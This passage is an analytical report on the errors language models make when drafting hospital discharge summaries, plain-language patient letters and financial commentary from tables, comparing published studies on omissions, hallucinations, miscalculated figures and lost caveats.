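A clinical informatics fellow and a fourth-year medical student rated 133 summaries made from MIMIC-III notes on a scale of 1 to 5. The summaries averaged 5 for correctness and 1 for completeness. Five summaries from the University of Illinois's own hospital scored 5 for correctness and 1.6 for completeness. *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, reports the same scores. About 86% of the MIMIC-III training sentences had the label "no section", and the researchers link this imbalance to the very short summaries.

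In one example, a stroke patient left hospital early. The doctor's summary records that cardiologists recommended repeat heart tests and an ultrasound scan of the heart. The system's summary mentions that the team consulted cardiology but omits this advice. Copying sentences from the record prevents invented sentences, but it could not have prevented this omission. It can also reproduce outdated sentences, such as "continue ramipril".

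Landes and colleagues did not test a language model on the same admissions, so their results cannot show whether the graph method makes fewer errors than a prompted model, or how many more facts it leaves out.

### What citations can show

Both MedAgentBrief and the graph method link statements to their sources, which makes the statements easier to check. But the links can be imprecise. In the *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary*, a citation leads to an entire progress note. The 11-sentence hospital course has only one citation, at the end, and several lines of the discharge plan have none.

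A citation can also point to a source that is itself wrong. If the draft lists ramipril as continued and links to the day 2 note, the reviewer will see that the note contradicts the draft. But if it links to the day 4 note, where someone left the old line in place, the citation will appear to confirm the error.

The draft does not mention the nodule, so there is no sentence to attach a citation to. A reviewer could open every link, find every statement correct and still not learn about the nodule. Software could list the notes that the draft does not cite, but this would miss facts left out of the draft that appear in notes it does cite. A progress note might support the sentence about creatinine and mention the nodule two lines later.

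Listing every sentence in the record that the draft doesn't cite would catch omissions, but the reviewer would then have to read most of the record. Even Lin and colleagues, who built a tool to detect omissions, found it impractical to have clinicians read whole records, so they could measure how many of the tool's warnings were right but not what share of all important omissions it found.

### Letting code calculate the figures

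For the company's commentary, code can do all the arithmetic. It takes revenue and operating profit from the income statement and calculates:

- Previous year's margin: 48 / 400 = 12.0%
- This year's margin: 42 / 420 = 10.0%
- Change: 10.0% − 12.0% = −2.0 percentage points

The code should pass the model a complete label, such as "full-year operating margin, change from previous year: −2.0 percentage points", to keep it from writing "by 2%". In a stricter design, the model writes "Operating margin fell by [margin change]" and code fills in the number and unit. Developers can test the calculation in advance, though a mistake in the formula would recur in every report that used it.

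The model can still put a correct figure into a false sentence:

| Draft | Error |
|---|---|
| "Margin fell by 2.0 percentage points in the fourth quarter." | Wrong period: the figure covers the full year |
| "Margin was 2.0 percentage points below budget." | Wrong comparison: the code used the previous year |
| "Higher wages reduced margin by 2.0 percentage points." | Invented cause: the accounts give no reason |

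A check that only compared numbers with the accounts would miss all three errors. The developer can prevent the first two errors by having code insert a longer phrase, such as "from 12.0% in the previous year to 10.0% this year". The reason for the fall still has to come from the finance department.

Dates in a discharge summary also involve arithmetic. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated summaries by a language model and gave one of the two lowest marks for correctness 35 times. In 26 of those cases, the problem initially appeared to be a wrong date for an event after the operation. Code could calculate these dates by counting days from the date of surgery. MORPHEUS already inserts dates this way, but Singh and colleagues did not test that feature separately, so their study doesn't show how many errors it prevents.

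The model also has to choose which facts to report, even when its arithmetic is correct. It could mention the 5% rise in revenue and omit the fall in profit. None of these calculations would reveal the loan covenant waiver.

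## Errors in AI-drafted discharge summaries and patient letters

When language models draft hospital summaries, the error doctors report most often is also a missing fact, like the covenant waiver. Invented facts are usually rarer, but the published rates for both vary widely. In the most informative studies, doctors check unedited drafts against the patients' notes and judge summaries written by other doctors in the same way.

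### Drafts and doctors' summaries compared

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), compared GPT-4 Turbo's drafts with the original summaries for 100 randomly selected admissions of three to six days. The model was given the free-text notes from each stay, except those about the discharge itself, and wrote the narrative part of the summary. Twenty-two senior physicians judged the drafts and the originals without knowing which was which. Two hospital doctors checked each pair against the notes for errors, and family doctors and doctors from nursing facilities joined them in rating overall quality.

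| Average number per summary | Model's draft | Doctor's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies (roughly, alterations) | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations (roughly, additions) | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The AI drafts contained 60% more errors than the doctors' summaries. They left out twice as much, and omissions made up about four-fifths of the difference in errors. Reviewers found the drafts less comprehensive but more concise and coherent, and rated their overall quality almost the same (3.67 out of 5 for the drafts and 3.77 for the doctors' summaries). A hospital that looked only at overall ratings could conclude that the drafts were as good as the doctors' summaries and miss the extra omissions.

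The doctors' summaries had slightly more hallucinations, though the difference could be due to chance. Some of these hallucinations may have been true facts missing from the notes.

The reviewers also scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7, where 1 means mild distress or inconvenience and 4 means possible permanent harm. The average score was just over 1.3 for both kinds of summary. Eleven errors scored 4 or more, six in the drafts and five in the doctors' summaries, and ten of the eleven were omissions. These few errors are the most important for a check to catch, but they can't be seen in the average.

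The patients were relatively straightforward. The researchers excluded anyone who moved between specialties or whose notes were too long for the version of GPT-4 available when they chose the cases.

Doctors in London took a much more favourable view of a smaller model, GPT-4o mini. Goldsmith and colleagues followed their nine-case test at Imperial with a far larger study, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*, published in November 2026. According to Imperial College London, the study covered 1,294 hospital stays. The model drafted summaries for half of them, and the other half kept the clinician's original summary. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries then judged them all without knowing whether the model or a clinician had written each one. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, gives the scores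 for potential harm from missing or incorrect information.

| Reviewers' judgement | AI drafts | Clinicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to sign with minor changes at most | 92% | 70% |
| Clinical summary scored 3 or more for potential harm | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Plan and requested actions scored 3 or more for potential harm | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The first and last rows of the table show that only 8% of the drafts needed more than minor changes, but 26.8% had a plan with a harm score of 3 or more. At least 18% of the drafts were therefore potentially harmful as written, even though small edits would have made them fit to sign. A small edit can correct a serious error. For example, adding one line about a repeat CT scan would count as a minor change. The approval rate is reassuring only if the doctor who signs notices such errors.

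The two halves of the Imperial study involved different patients, whereas UCSF's reviewers saw two summaries of the same stay. The median stay was three days, so the results may not hold for long and complicated admissions. The reviewers were also people who write summaries, and Imperial's next step is to find out whether the drafts are useful to the GPs who receive them.

Even so, the contrast with UCSF is probably due mainly to the quality of the human summaries. In London, the reviewers would have sent back 30% of the clinicians' summaries for more than minor changes, although these were the real summaries on file. At UCSF, the doctors' summaries averaged only 0.36 out of 7 for harm, compared with 0.84 for the drafts. Drafts of equal quality could therefore be better than the doctors' summaries in London and worse than those at UCSF.

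A Dutch academic hospital obtained results closer to UCSF's. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians judged 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were AI-generated. The AI drafts came from a tool inside the hospital's record system. The clinicians scored them about the same as the doctors' summaries for correctness but lower for completeness. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. They rejected nine of the AI summaries outright.

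Smaller comparisons have had mixed results. In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, three evaluators preferred human summaries of 20 children's orthopaedic histories to ChatGPT-4o's, especially for their descriptions of the accident and where things happened. JUCM, an urgent care journal, describes a Korean study of 50 emergency cases in which a model's unedited drafts scored higher for completeness than manually written notes (4.34 against 4.03 out of 5). The drafts' completeness score fell to 4.23 after physicians edited them. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports that NYU Langone physicians changed less of the model's text than of other doctors' text when asked to bring hospital course summaries up to a set standard.

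### What doctors report when they use the drafts

Stanford tested MedAgentBrief, its staged drafting system, on patients who were still in hospital. For ten weeks in 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received a new draft, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, for each patient every morning. The physicians could ignore the drafts but used the text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

They also sent feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm even if nobody edited them, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. That leaves 11 with some potential for mild harm. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* gives 21 instead of 11, which would bring the total to 110.

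The draft with the moderate rating correctly reported that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It did not mention that the nine-day course of treatment was already complete, or that the tablets were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A GP could have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

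These percentages probably understate the system's errors. The feedback covers 40% of the drafts that physicians used but only 7% of those they did not. If they ignored a draft because it was poor, its errors are unlikely to be in the figures. Nobody searched the records independently, so the 25% includes only omissions that a physician noticed. TechTarget quotes the researchers as saying that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but this is necessarily true of omissions that physicians identified and doesn't show whether they missed others.

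Doctors can also learn something new from a draft. April Liang, a Stanford physician and one of the researchers, told the university about a summary that highlighted a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the hospital stay but which the patient's own doctor needed to know about. She found the drafts most useful for patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before they went home.

The physicians felt that each draft saved them more than ten minutes. In computer logs, the median time per summary fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Their burnout scores also fell, but only ten physicians answered both surveys and there was no comparison group. Stanford University's explanation is that correcting a text feels easier than writing one.

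Doctors who tried Epic's chart summary tool also complained far more about missing facts than about invented ones. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) analysed comments by ten physicians on 147 summaries at the University of California, San Diego. They counted 46 comments about missing information, 27 about the limit on how much text the tool could take in, 20 about confusing content and five about hallucinations. The tool summarises selected earlier notes for emergency and outpatient doctors, so these were not discharge summaries.

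This limit explains only some of the omissions. One summary left out that a patient was having tests before a kidney transplant, although the tool had read a note that mentioned them. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which had a context window of only 8,192 tokens, and one fixed instruction for every department. An emergency doctor and a family doctor need different facts from the same chart, so a summary written from a single instruction is likely to leave out something that one of them needs.

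### Why the published rates differ so much

Older studies produced some of the highest and lowest error rates that are still cited. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency visits at UCSF, each from a single doctor's note of about 800 words. Two emergency doctors in training checked every summary and found hallucinations in 42%, omissions in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%. A third of the summaries had no errors.

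Part of the 42% comes from how the researchers prepared the notes. The software they used to remove identifying details sometimes removed medical information too. GPT-4 filled these gaps with guesses, which account for 15 of the 48 hallucinations the reviewers classified. In the most serious case, it wrote that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was migraine. A hospital that gave the model complete notes would avoid this problem, though real records also have gaps.

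Asgari and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company Tortus AI, reported much lower rates for consultation notes, at 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions. These rates are per sentence, so the share of notes with at least one error can be much higher.

Suppose a draft has 30 sentences, each with a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that one in the third sentence makes one in the tenth neither more nor less likely. Then:

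- Chance that one sentence is free of hallucinations: 1 − 0.0147 = 0.9853
- Chance that all 30 sentences are: 0.9853³⁰ ≈ 0.64
- Chance that the draft contains at least one: 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, or 36%

For a 50-sentence draft, the result is 52%. A rate of 1.47% per sentence is therefore compatible with 42% per document.

The hallucinations are probably not independent, because a confusing record may cause several in the same draft. The average would still be 30 × 0.0147, or 0.44 per draft. The share of drafts containing any would be at most 44%, which assumes no draft has more than one, and would fall to about 15% if they always came in threes.

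The omission rate must be measured per sentence of the source, because omitted information doesn't appear in the draft. At a rate of 3.45%, a note based on a 100-sentence consultation would leave out important information from three or four sentences on average. If omissions were independent, 97% of such notes would have at least one.

The figures in the following table therefore measure quite different things:

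| Study | What the model worked from | What the figures count | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Consultation transcripts | Share of sentences | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Williams and colleagues | One emergency note | Share of summaries with at least one | 42% | 47% |
| Stanford University | Admission and progress notes | Share of rated summaries in which a physician reported any | 2% | 25% |
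| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | Free-text notes from the stay | Average number per summary | 0.23 | 1.75 |
| Kahl and colleagues | Selected earlier notes | Comments on 147 summaries | 5 | 46 |

The source material matters as well as the unit. A consultation is a single conversation, usually about a few problems, and it contains most of what the note needs. A hospital chart contains far more information, so the model has more chances to select the wrong details.

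Newer models have reduced some errors more than others. Williams and colleagues ran the same 100 notes through GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. With GPT-4, the share of summaries with inaccuracies was 10% rather than 36%, and the share with hallucinations was 42% rather than 64%, but the share with omissions was nearly the same, at 47% rather than 50%. Later models may not follow this pattern, and none of these studies tested a model that was current in late 2026. But the results are a reason not to assume that a model that invents less will also leave out less.

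The error count also depends on who is checking. At UCSF, two reviewers examined every summary and a third merged their lists, whereas the physicians at Stanford also had patients to see. Even clinicians who answer the same detailed questions often disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians in Flanders, nearly all of them doctors, each assessed 30 summaries. When they judged whether an item was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it, their agreement was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

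*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of this kind, gives a range of published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which had analysed the risk to patients. A hospital would learn little about how its own tool will perform from any single rate in that range. It would need a study with similar source records, a similar model and reviewers who had time to read the chart.

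### Where the harmful errors occur

The Flemish exercise gives the clearest breakdown by section. GPT-4o summarised Dutch discharge letters that researchers had made by altering real ones. Summarising these letters was easier than drafting from a chart because a doctor had already selected the facts. Clinicians marked each item as correct or gave a reason it was not.

| Section of the summary | Correct | Information missing | Irrelevant detail | Hallucination |
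|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 67.8% | 18.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| Conclusion | 68.4% | 25.9% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| General details | 72.8% | 3.4% | 20.1% | 3.8% |
| Investigations | 74.1% | 22.9% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Follow-up | 80.0% | 11.2% | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Hospital course | 81.1% | 12.8% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Medical history | 83.7% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Medicines had the lowest share of correct items and the most hallucinations. Deschepper found that most of these hallucinations were about whether a medicine was new, stopped or changed, and that the drug itself was usually right. In one case, the letter listed vitamin D on admission but not at discharge, and the model called it "unchanged". "Ramipril continued" is the same kind of mistake. A reviewer who checks only that each drug name appears in the record would miss both errors.

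Some of the low score may be due to the prompt's instruction to "show temporary medication", because the clinicians disagreed about which medicines that covered. Drug errors also occur outside summaries of written records. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England found AI scribes getting drug names wrong in NHS consultations.

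Models tend to invent follow-up plans because most discharge documents contain them. In the emergency summaries, 33 of the 48 hallucinations were unrelated to redacted text, and 27 of those 33 concerned what should happen after the visit. GPT-4 added specialist appointments 11 times, in one case with both rheumatology and neurology, though the note mentioned neither. It added advice on when to return to hospital seven times. Telling a patient to come back if the pain gets worse is usually harmless, unlike listing an appointment that nobody has booked.

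The model also presented old plans as current ones. One emergency note contained a shift-change plan to follow up laboratory results and advice from psychiatry, followed by a later entry that the patient was safe to go home. GPT-4 reported the earlier plan as the final one. Because that plan was in the record, a check for unsupported statements might well miss this error.

None of these breakdowns counts pending results. An example from *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated family-practice records, suggests what can go wrong. A model wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medicine because the diabetes was getting worse. The doctor had raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the next test of blood sugar control had not yet been done. The model's invented explanation implied that there was already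 a test result, so a reader would have no reason to look for the real one when it arrived.

In the same study, clinicians found 11 inaccurate or invented statements in the model's summaries and 12 in summaries written by other clinicians.

Diagnostic uncertainty is easy to lose in a short summary because brevity favours definite statements. In the Stanford study, the omissions that physicians described fell into three groups: plans for stable long-term conditions, details that deserved more emphasis, and diagnostic doubt or alternative diagnoses still under consideration. If a patient's notes said "probable pneumonia, heart failure not excluded" and the draft said only "pneumonia", the draft would be shorter and read better. But the GP would have less reason to suspect heart failure if the patient became breathless again.

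Changes in a single word can have similar effects. A physician who tested Epic's tool complained that a cardiologist had described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" but the summary called it "moderate". Kahl and colleagues count this as a hallucination, though in this report's terms it is an alteration. Their discussion of the case reverses the two words, but either change could affect treatment. One of GPT-4's emergency summaries described a patient as a former smoker. According to the note, the patient was a former drinker who had never smoked.

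Most errors in all these sections would do little damage. The two UCSF studies used the same harm scale, and nine errors in their model-written text scored 4 or more. Seven were omissions, one was an inaccuracy and one was the invented stroke. The omissions in the emergency summaries included an eye pressure measurement and the fact that staff had triggered the hospital's emergency response for a suspected stroke. The errors with the worst potential consequences were therefore mainly omissions, which a reader could not see in the text, though nine is a small number and only one doctor scored the emergency summaries.

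### Patient letters and plain-language versions

Models that write for patients usually rewrite a finished discharge summary in everyday words. Most research has tested whether the result is easier to read, and it generally is. In an early study reported by Applied Clinical Trials (2024), Zaretsky and colleagues concluded that their prompt made discharge summaries highly readable and understandable. They devised their own questionnaire because no validated one existed, and they did not compare the results with patient versions written by people.

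Kumar and colleagues found that language models substantially improved patients' comprehension of discharge summaries (reported in Xi, 2026, *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*). Researchers at Stony Brook University found that a model's care plans were simpler and more concise than doctors' (reported in Spangler, 2026, *Study*, Newsday).

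Awesome Capital's blog post *AI Beats Physicians After-Visit Summaries for Hospital Patients* (2026) describes research presented at a 2026 conference of hospital doctors. The study compared patient summaries written by two models, Copilot and Gemma, with those written by clinicians. The models' summaries were rated better for accuracy, readability and how easily a patient could act on them. The researchers found no increase in the risk of harm.

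These results are encouraging, but a comprehension test usually measures only whether the patient understood the letter. A patient can fully understand a letter that omits the repeat CT scan. Leaving out a difficult fact may even raise the score, because there is less to understand.

Readability formulas have the same weakness. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, which Williams and colleagues used for their emergency summaries, estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

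Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "Do not take ramipril until your GP has checked your blood test" has 12 words and 16 syllables, which gives a grade of 4.8. "Take all your pills as before" has six words and seven syllables, which gives a grade of 0.5. The second sentence is much easier to read according to the formula, but it is dangerous advice for the patient with pneumonia.

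Simplification tends to remove exactly the details that make an instruction usable, such as names, dates, conditions and degrees of certainty. The patient's discharge summary might lose them like this:

| Discharge summary | Plain-language letter | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ramipril stopped because of kidney injury; reconsider after blood test on day 9 | "We stopped one of your blood pressure tablets." | Which tablet, why, and what has to happen before it restarts |
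| 9 mm lung nodule; repeat CT in three months | "Your scan showed a small spot. These are usually harmless." | The second scan and its date |
| Creatinine 98, then 164, now 121 µmol/L | "Your kidneys have recovered." | The recovery is only partial |

The letter's line about the scan contains nothing false and would probably reassure the patient, but it also removes their only reason to ring the surgery if no appointment arrives. The line about the kidneys is an alteration, although a busy reviewer could take "recovered" as a fair translation of a falling creatinine.

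There is little evidence on how often such losses occur. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, researchers had two models write discharge instructions for patients and looked for dangerous omissions and hallucinations. They picked out suspicious cases, partly by looking for texts that shared few words with the originals. They described examples but did not estimate a rate because they found the errors too difficult to label reliably. Their method would also tend to miss a letter that copied most of the original but left out one vital line.

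A letter written from a discharge summary carries over the summary's errors and omissions. If a model keeps 90% of the important facts when it drafts the summary, and 90% of those when it writes the letter, only 81% reach the patient. Checking the letter against the summary would reveal only the facts lost in writing the letter.

Patients are in a weak position to notice these errors. They rarely know what a radiologist wrote about a scan or which test results are still pending. Patients who were confused, sedated or very ill may not even remember conversations on the ward.

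When a model adds explanations to a letter, as GPT-4 did in *What's Going On With Me*, the patient has no way to tell which statements came from the record, because general facts about pneumonia and specific facts about the stay are written in the same friendly style. For example, "most people feel better within a few weeks" could be the model's general knowledge or the ward doctor's judgement of this patient's case.

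In one study, patients who received plain-language AI summaries before seeing a neurosurgeon reported better interactions (Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations*). The surgeon could correct any misunderstanding during the appointment. Patients who misunderstand a discharge letter at home may not speak to a doctor again until after a follow-up blood test is overdue.

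## Errors in financial text drafted from tables

Financial commentary starts from a tidier record than a discharge summary. Revenue and profit sit in labelled rows and columns, and the accounts give one right figure for each. A model can still misreport the invented company's results in many ways:

| Error | Draft | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cell | "Operating profit was 420m." | 420m is the revenue; operating profit was 42m |
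| Wrong period | "Operating profit was 48m." | That was the previous year's profit |
| Wrong scale | "Revenue was 420,000." | The table is in thousands, so 420,000 means 420m |
| Wrong sign | "Operating profit rose by 6m." | It fell by 6m |
| Percentage confused with percentage points | "Margin fell by 2%." | It fell by two percentage points, or about 17% |
| Wrong calculation | "Operating profit fell by 14.3%." | The model divided 6 by this year's 42 instead of last year's 48; the fall was 12.5% |
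| Invented cause | "Profit fell because of energy costs." | The accounts give no reason |
| Unfavourable fact left out | "Revenue grew by 5% to 420m." | The draft never mentions the covenant waiver |

The first six errors are alterations, the invented cause is an addition and the last is an omission. Some are much easier to notice than others. An operating profit of 420m on revenue of 420m is obviously wrong, but an incorrect figure of 48m looks reasonable and appears in the next column of the accounts.

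### Restoring hidden figures

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, built a test of whether models can get such figures right. They worked from the annual reports that S&P 500 companies, the largest listed in the US, filed in 2024:

1. They took management's commentary on the results and picked ten sentences at random from each report.
2. Software found the numbers that came with a unit, such as "$150 million".
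3. Three leading models judged whether a reader could work out each number from the report's tables and nearby text. The researchers kept a number only if all three agreed.
4. They hid the number and asked a model to restore it, using the tables, the sentence introducing each table, and the sentences on either side of the gap.
5. Software compared the answer with the original, treating "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" as equal.

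This produced 2,406 hidden numbers from 453 companies. Financial experts also prepared a smaller set of 300 from nine companies. The researchers sorted the numbers into four levels by the reasoning each required. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the experts' set and the second is for the larger set.

| Level, with an example from the invented company | Items | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
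|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup: revenue was 420m | 212 / 1,606 | 96.7% / 91.8% | 96.2% / 97.0% | 93.9% / 91.1% | 66.0% / 34.7% |
| One measure compared, usually over time: revenue rose by 5% | 58 / 635 | 91.4% / 94.0% | 93.1% / 82.6% | 87.9% / 90.4% | 36.2% / 40.9% |
| Two measures combined: margin was 10% | 22 / 135 | 95.5% / 96.3% | 81.8% / 94.1% | 72.7% / 77.8% | 31.8% / 53.3% |
| Three or more values, or several steps: margin fell by two percentage points | 8 / 10 | 75.0% / 90.0% | 37.5% / 80.0% | 37.5% / 30.0% | 0% / 10.0% |

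In the experts' set, accuracy mostly falls as the calculations become harder. This pattern is much weaker in the larger set, where Gemini did slightly better at combining two measures than at looking up one. Models assigned the difficulty levels in the larger set, which may explain part of the difference. The hardest level has only eight items in one set and ten in the other, so one answer changes a score at that level by at least ten percentage points.

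The two best models in FAITH scored 90% and 80% on the hardest calculations in the larger set, and only weaker models fell to near 0%. Panda (2026) incorrectly attributes the near 0% scores to the top models in *FINVERBENCH*, a benchmark for detecting errors planted in financial statements.

There are other reasons for caution. Claude Sonnet 4's published overall accuracy in the larger set is 95.6%, but its scores by level work out to about 92%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The three models that chose the questions are also the three strongest in the table. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only questions the models chose unanimously may have removed the hardest ones.

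Scale errors were common. Llama often found the right digits but wrote "$150" for "$150 million", and correcting this mistake alone would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

In a harder example, the models had to work out how much a property fund paid for a 90% interest in a venture that then bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude overlooked the mortgage and answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of the full price. A table elsewhere in the report gave the owner's 18.1% share of the mortgage as $7.2 million, which implies a total debt of about $40 million. That leaves about $22 million for the investors to pay, and 90% of that is about $20 million. Only Gemini reached the right answer, $20.2 million.

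All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and results for newer ones come from different tasks. *FinTradeBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest accuracy on Vals Finance Agent v2, another financial benchmark, at 61.44%. Because the questions differ, this score does not show that newer models are worse at reading tables.

### Training that taught a model to invent amounts

A company might try to reduce errors by fine-tuning a model, or training it further on examples from the company's field. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tried this with Mistral-7B, a small and now old open model. They trained one version on 1,000 artificial examples of financial writing tasks, such as summaries and lists of risks. They trained another on those examples plus 500 questions and answers about financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises.

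The original model and both fine-tuned versions then summarised 240 short financial texts, 80 of them from real annual reports. Half the texts contained no absolute amounts, so a faithful summary of those could not contain any either. Li and Liu use "hallucination" for figures and quantitative claims without support in the text, and sort them by how hard they are to detect:

| Level and example | How to detect it | Original model | Trained on writing | Also trained on concepts and calculation |
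|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "USD 1.3 billion" | Search for amounts with a currency | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| 2: "3.3 billion" | Extract numbers and compare them with the source | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| 3: "maintained stable debt levels" | Understand the claim and look for support | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

The percentages are shares of summaries. The paper's abstract gives 98% for the highest figure, but its results tables give 90.8%. Most of the original model's apparent errors were false alarms, where the model had correctly copied an amount or a phrase such as "remained stable". Two people checked a sample and found that the software had missed almost half the errors at levels 2 and 3, so the true rates for the fine-tuned versions are probably higher.

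One source text reported that data centre revenue had risen by 142%, and the original model repeated this correctly. The version trained on writing instead gave growth of 13%, revenue of USD 1.3 billion and operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million, and wrote that operating income had declined because of higher costs. None of these figures were in the source, and neither was the decline or its cause.

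The same phrases appeared in summaries of unrelated companies. "Operating cash flow of USD" occurred in 97% of this version's summaries, and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37%. The model had apparently learned what a financial summary usually contains and filled in the expected items whether or not they were in the source. A company can easily check for this by searching a batch of drafts for amounts that recur across different businesses.

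Training on calculations improved the model's arithmetic. In a separate test, a version trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of problems, while the original did so on none. But a model also has to learn when to leave a number out, and this training did not teach that.

Li and Liu argue that the calculation exercises made the inventions worse. To rule out the amount of training as the cause, they trained another version on 3,500 writing examples, and its level 1 rate was only 64.6%. But that version often got stuck repeating one sentence, so it had less opportunity to invent anything. The comparison is therefore weak, and a larger model with better training examples might behave quite differently.

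Outside finance, *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) also found that fine-tuning could make text look better without making it more faithful. The fine-tuned model matched human-written descriptions of tables most closely, but in a manual check of 30 descriptions from each model, only 27% of its were faithful, compared with 47% before fine-tuning. It more often swapped one name or item for another.

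### Errors in whole investment memos

Restoring one number is much easier than writing a report. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four systems write full investment memos about 30 large US companies over 12 quarters. The systems worked from official filings and related company documents containing both tables and prose. Software split the 1,440 memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the same documents.

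| System | Claims per memo | Claims contradicted by the documents | Memos with at least one | Memos expected if errors were independent | Contradictions per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 68% | 3.02 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 47% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% | 43% | 1.41 |
| qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% | 47% | 1.54 |

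The fifth column uses the same calculation as the 30-sentence clinical draft. If Codex's errors were independent, the chance of a memo without errors would be 0.9823 to the power of 63.2, or about 32%, so 68% of memos would have at least one. The actual share with errors is much lower because Codex's errors cluster. It produced the most memos with no contradictions, but also 25 with six or more, so a reviewer who finds one error in a Codex memo has good reason to check everything else in it.

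Most of the contradictions were wrong values, and between 6% and 25% were miscalculated growth rates. Codex also wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure when it had. In a memo about the retailer Home Depot, it listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", although the earnings release showed a 0.8% increase. Like the "Not documented during admission" line in the newborns' discharge summaries, this omission looks like caution, and a reader who trusts it will not look for the figure.

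The same memo gives net sales of $39.7 billion for the quarter, then sales of $52.8 billion for building materials alone, which is presumably a full-year figure. It also lists a 0.3% fall in decor sales, but the next sentence states that nothing listed had declined. A careful reader could catch both problems without checking the accounts.

An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found subtler mistakes. In some, the model took a figure from the neighbouring row of a table of company forecasts. In others, it confused operating cash flow with free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending. Some memos presented events from after the reporting period as established facts.

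The published rates leave out several kinds of error. Luo and colleagues counted a claim as wrong only if the documents contradicted it, so an invented reason for a fall in profit could go uncounted if no filing gave a different one. Between 5% and 11% of claims were checkable but remained unresolved. People confirmed 188 of 200 sampled contradictions, but the paper has blanks where the results of a similar check on "verified" claims should be, so readers can't tell how many errors the software passed as correct.

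### Missing caveats, invented causes and tone

A commentary can also mislead even when every figure in it is right. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of having a model shorten a company's own account of its results. The study used 300 management commentaries from quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. GPT-5.4-mini cut each text to about 4% of its length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the outlook for the shares was good, neutral or bad.

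The judgement changed in 31.5% of cases for the management commentaries. It changed in 7.0% when the models reread the original, so random variation explains only a small part of the effect. For earnings calls, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%.

The summaries tended to keep headline results and lose the facts that qualified them. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the commentaries but 9% in the summaries. When the missing context was put back into summaries that had changed a judgement, the original judgement returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when the same number of random or routine facts was added. The loss of context was therefore probably one cause of the changes, though not the only one.

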